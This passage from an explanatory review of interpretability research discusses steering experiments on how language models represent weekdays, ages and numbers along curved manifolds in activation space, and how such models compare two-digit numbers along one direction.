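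Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same questions but steered the weekday's own token in layer 2. The outputs changed in steps, staying nearly constant around each day and changing quickly between days. The same movement along the ring changed layer 28 activations at the end of the question 3.6 times as much between days as at the days themselves. Equal distances along the layer 2 ring therefore do not produce equal changes in behaviour. This experiment changed the token as well as the layer, but in a separate set of sentences the steps grew sharper from layer to layer, which suggests that depth matters.

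They also looked for ordinary sentences that would place an activation between two days. Steering partway from Monday to Tuesday makes the model divide its prediction between them, so they tried sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The activations stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the ring. When the sentence made both days equally likely, they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when it gave a single day. They also tested time of day, but moving a weekday's activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change off the ring shifted it by one to two hours.

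This is good evidence against treating the weekday ring as continuous, though it may not extend to other concepts, such as age and colour, which vary more finely than the seven weekdays. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands why networks are less sensitive near some activations than others.

Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the letters and ages themselves. Because the spline passes exactly through each average, a curve drawn through the ages in a shuffled order would make the model's answers follow that order too, so the ordered transitions in these tasks are largely a consequence of the fit. A comparison with shuffled curves would show whether the correct order also gives more natural outputs between the averages. The problem is smaller for weekdays and months, because their order was read from the first two principal components and the researchers specified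 only that the curve should close.

These results are compatible with the finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama adds months and weekdays in base ten, because the model computes that sum ten layers before the layer that Wurgaft and colleagues steered. The experiments by Gupta and colleagues are consistent with this order. Steering the weekday in the question changed the answer as intended about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, but stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the end of the question had no effect before layer 18 but worked 83 per cent of the time by layer 31. Distance around the late circle can therefore predict how the answer changes without showing how the model computed the answer.

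### Comparing numbers along one direction

The bends in a curve may hardly matter for some questions. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on picking the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model represents the numbers on a curve, but it compares them largely by their positions along a single direction.

An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's position to the token of the second number, where the two positions lie along nearly perpendicular directions. These directions span a plane in which a straight line separates pairs whose first number is larger from pairs whose second number is larger. Neurons in that layer compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine the results. Changing an activation within this plane was enough to change the model's choice of number. The last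 step of line-breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku works much the same way.

In the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, the answer was always a value on the curve, such as a day or an age, so the outputs could form a curve of their own. Hindupur and colleagues asked a question with only two possible answers, the first number or the second. A pullback metric based on that choice would give almost no length to the curve's other dimensions, even though adding the same numbers might require them.
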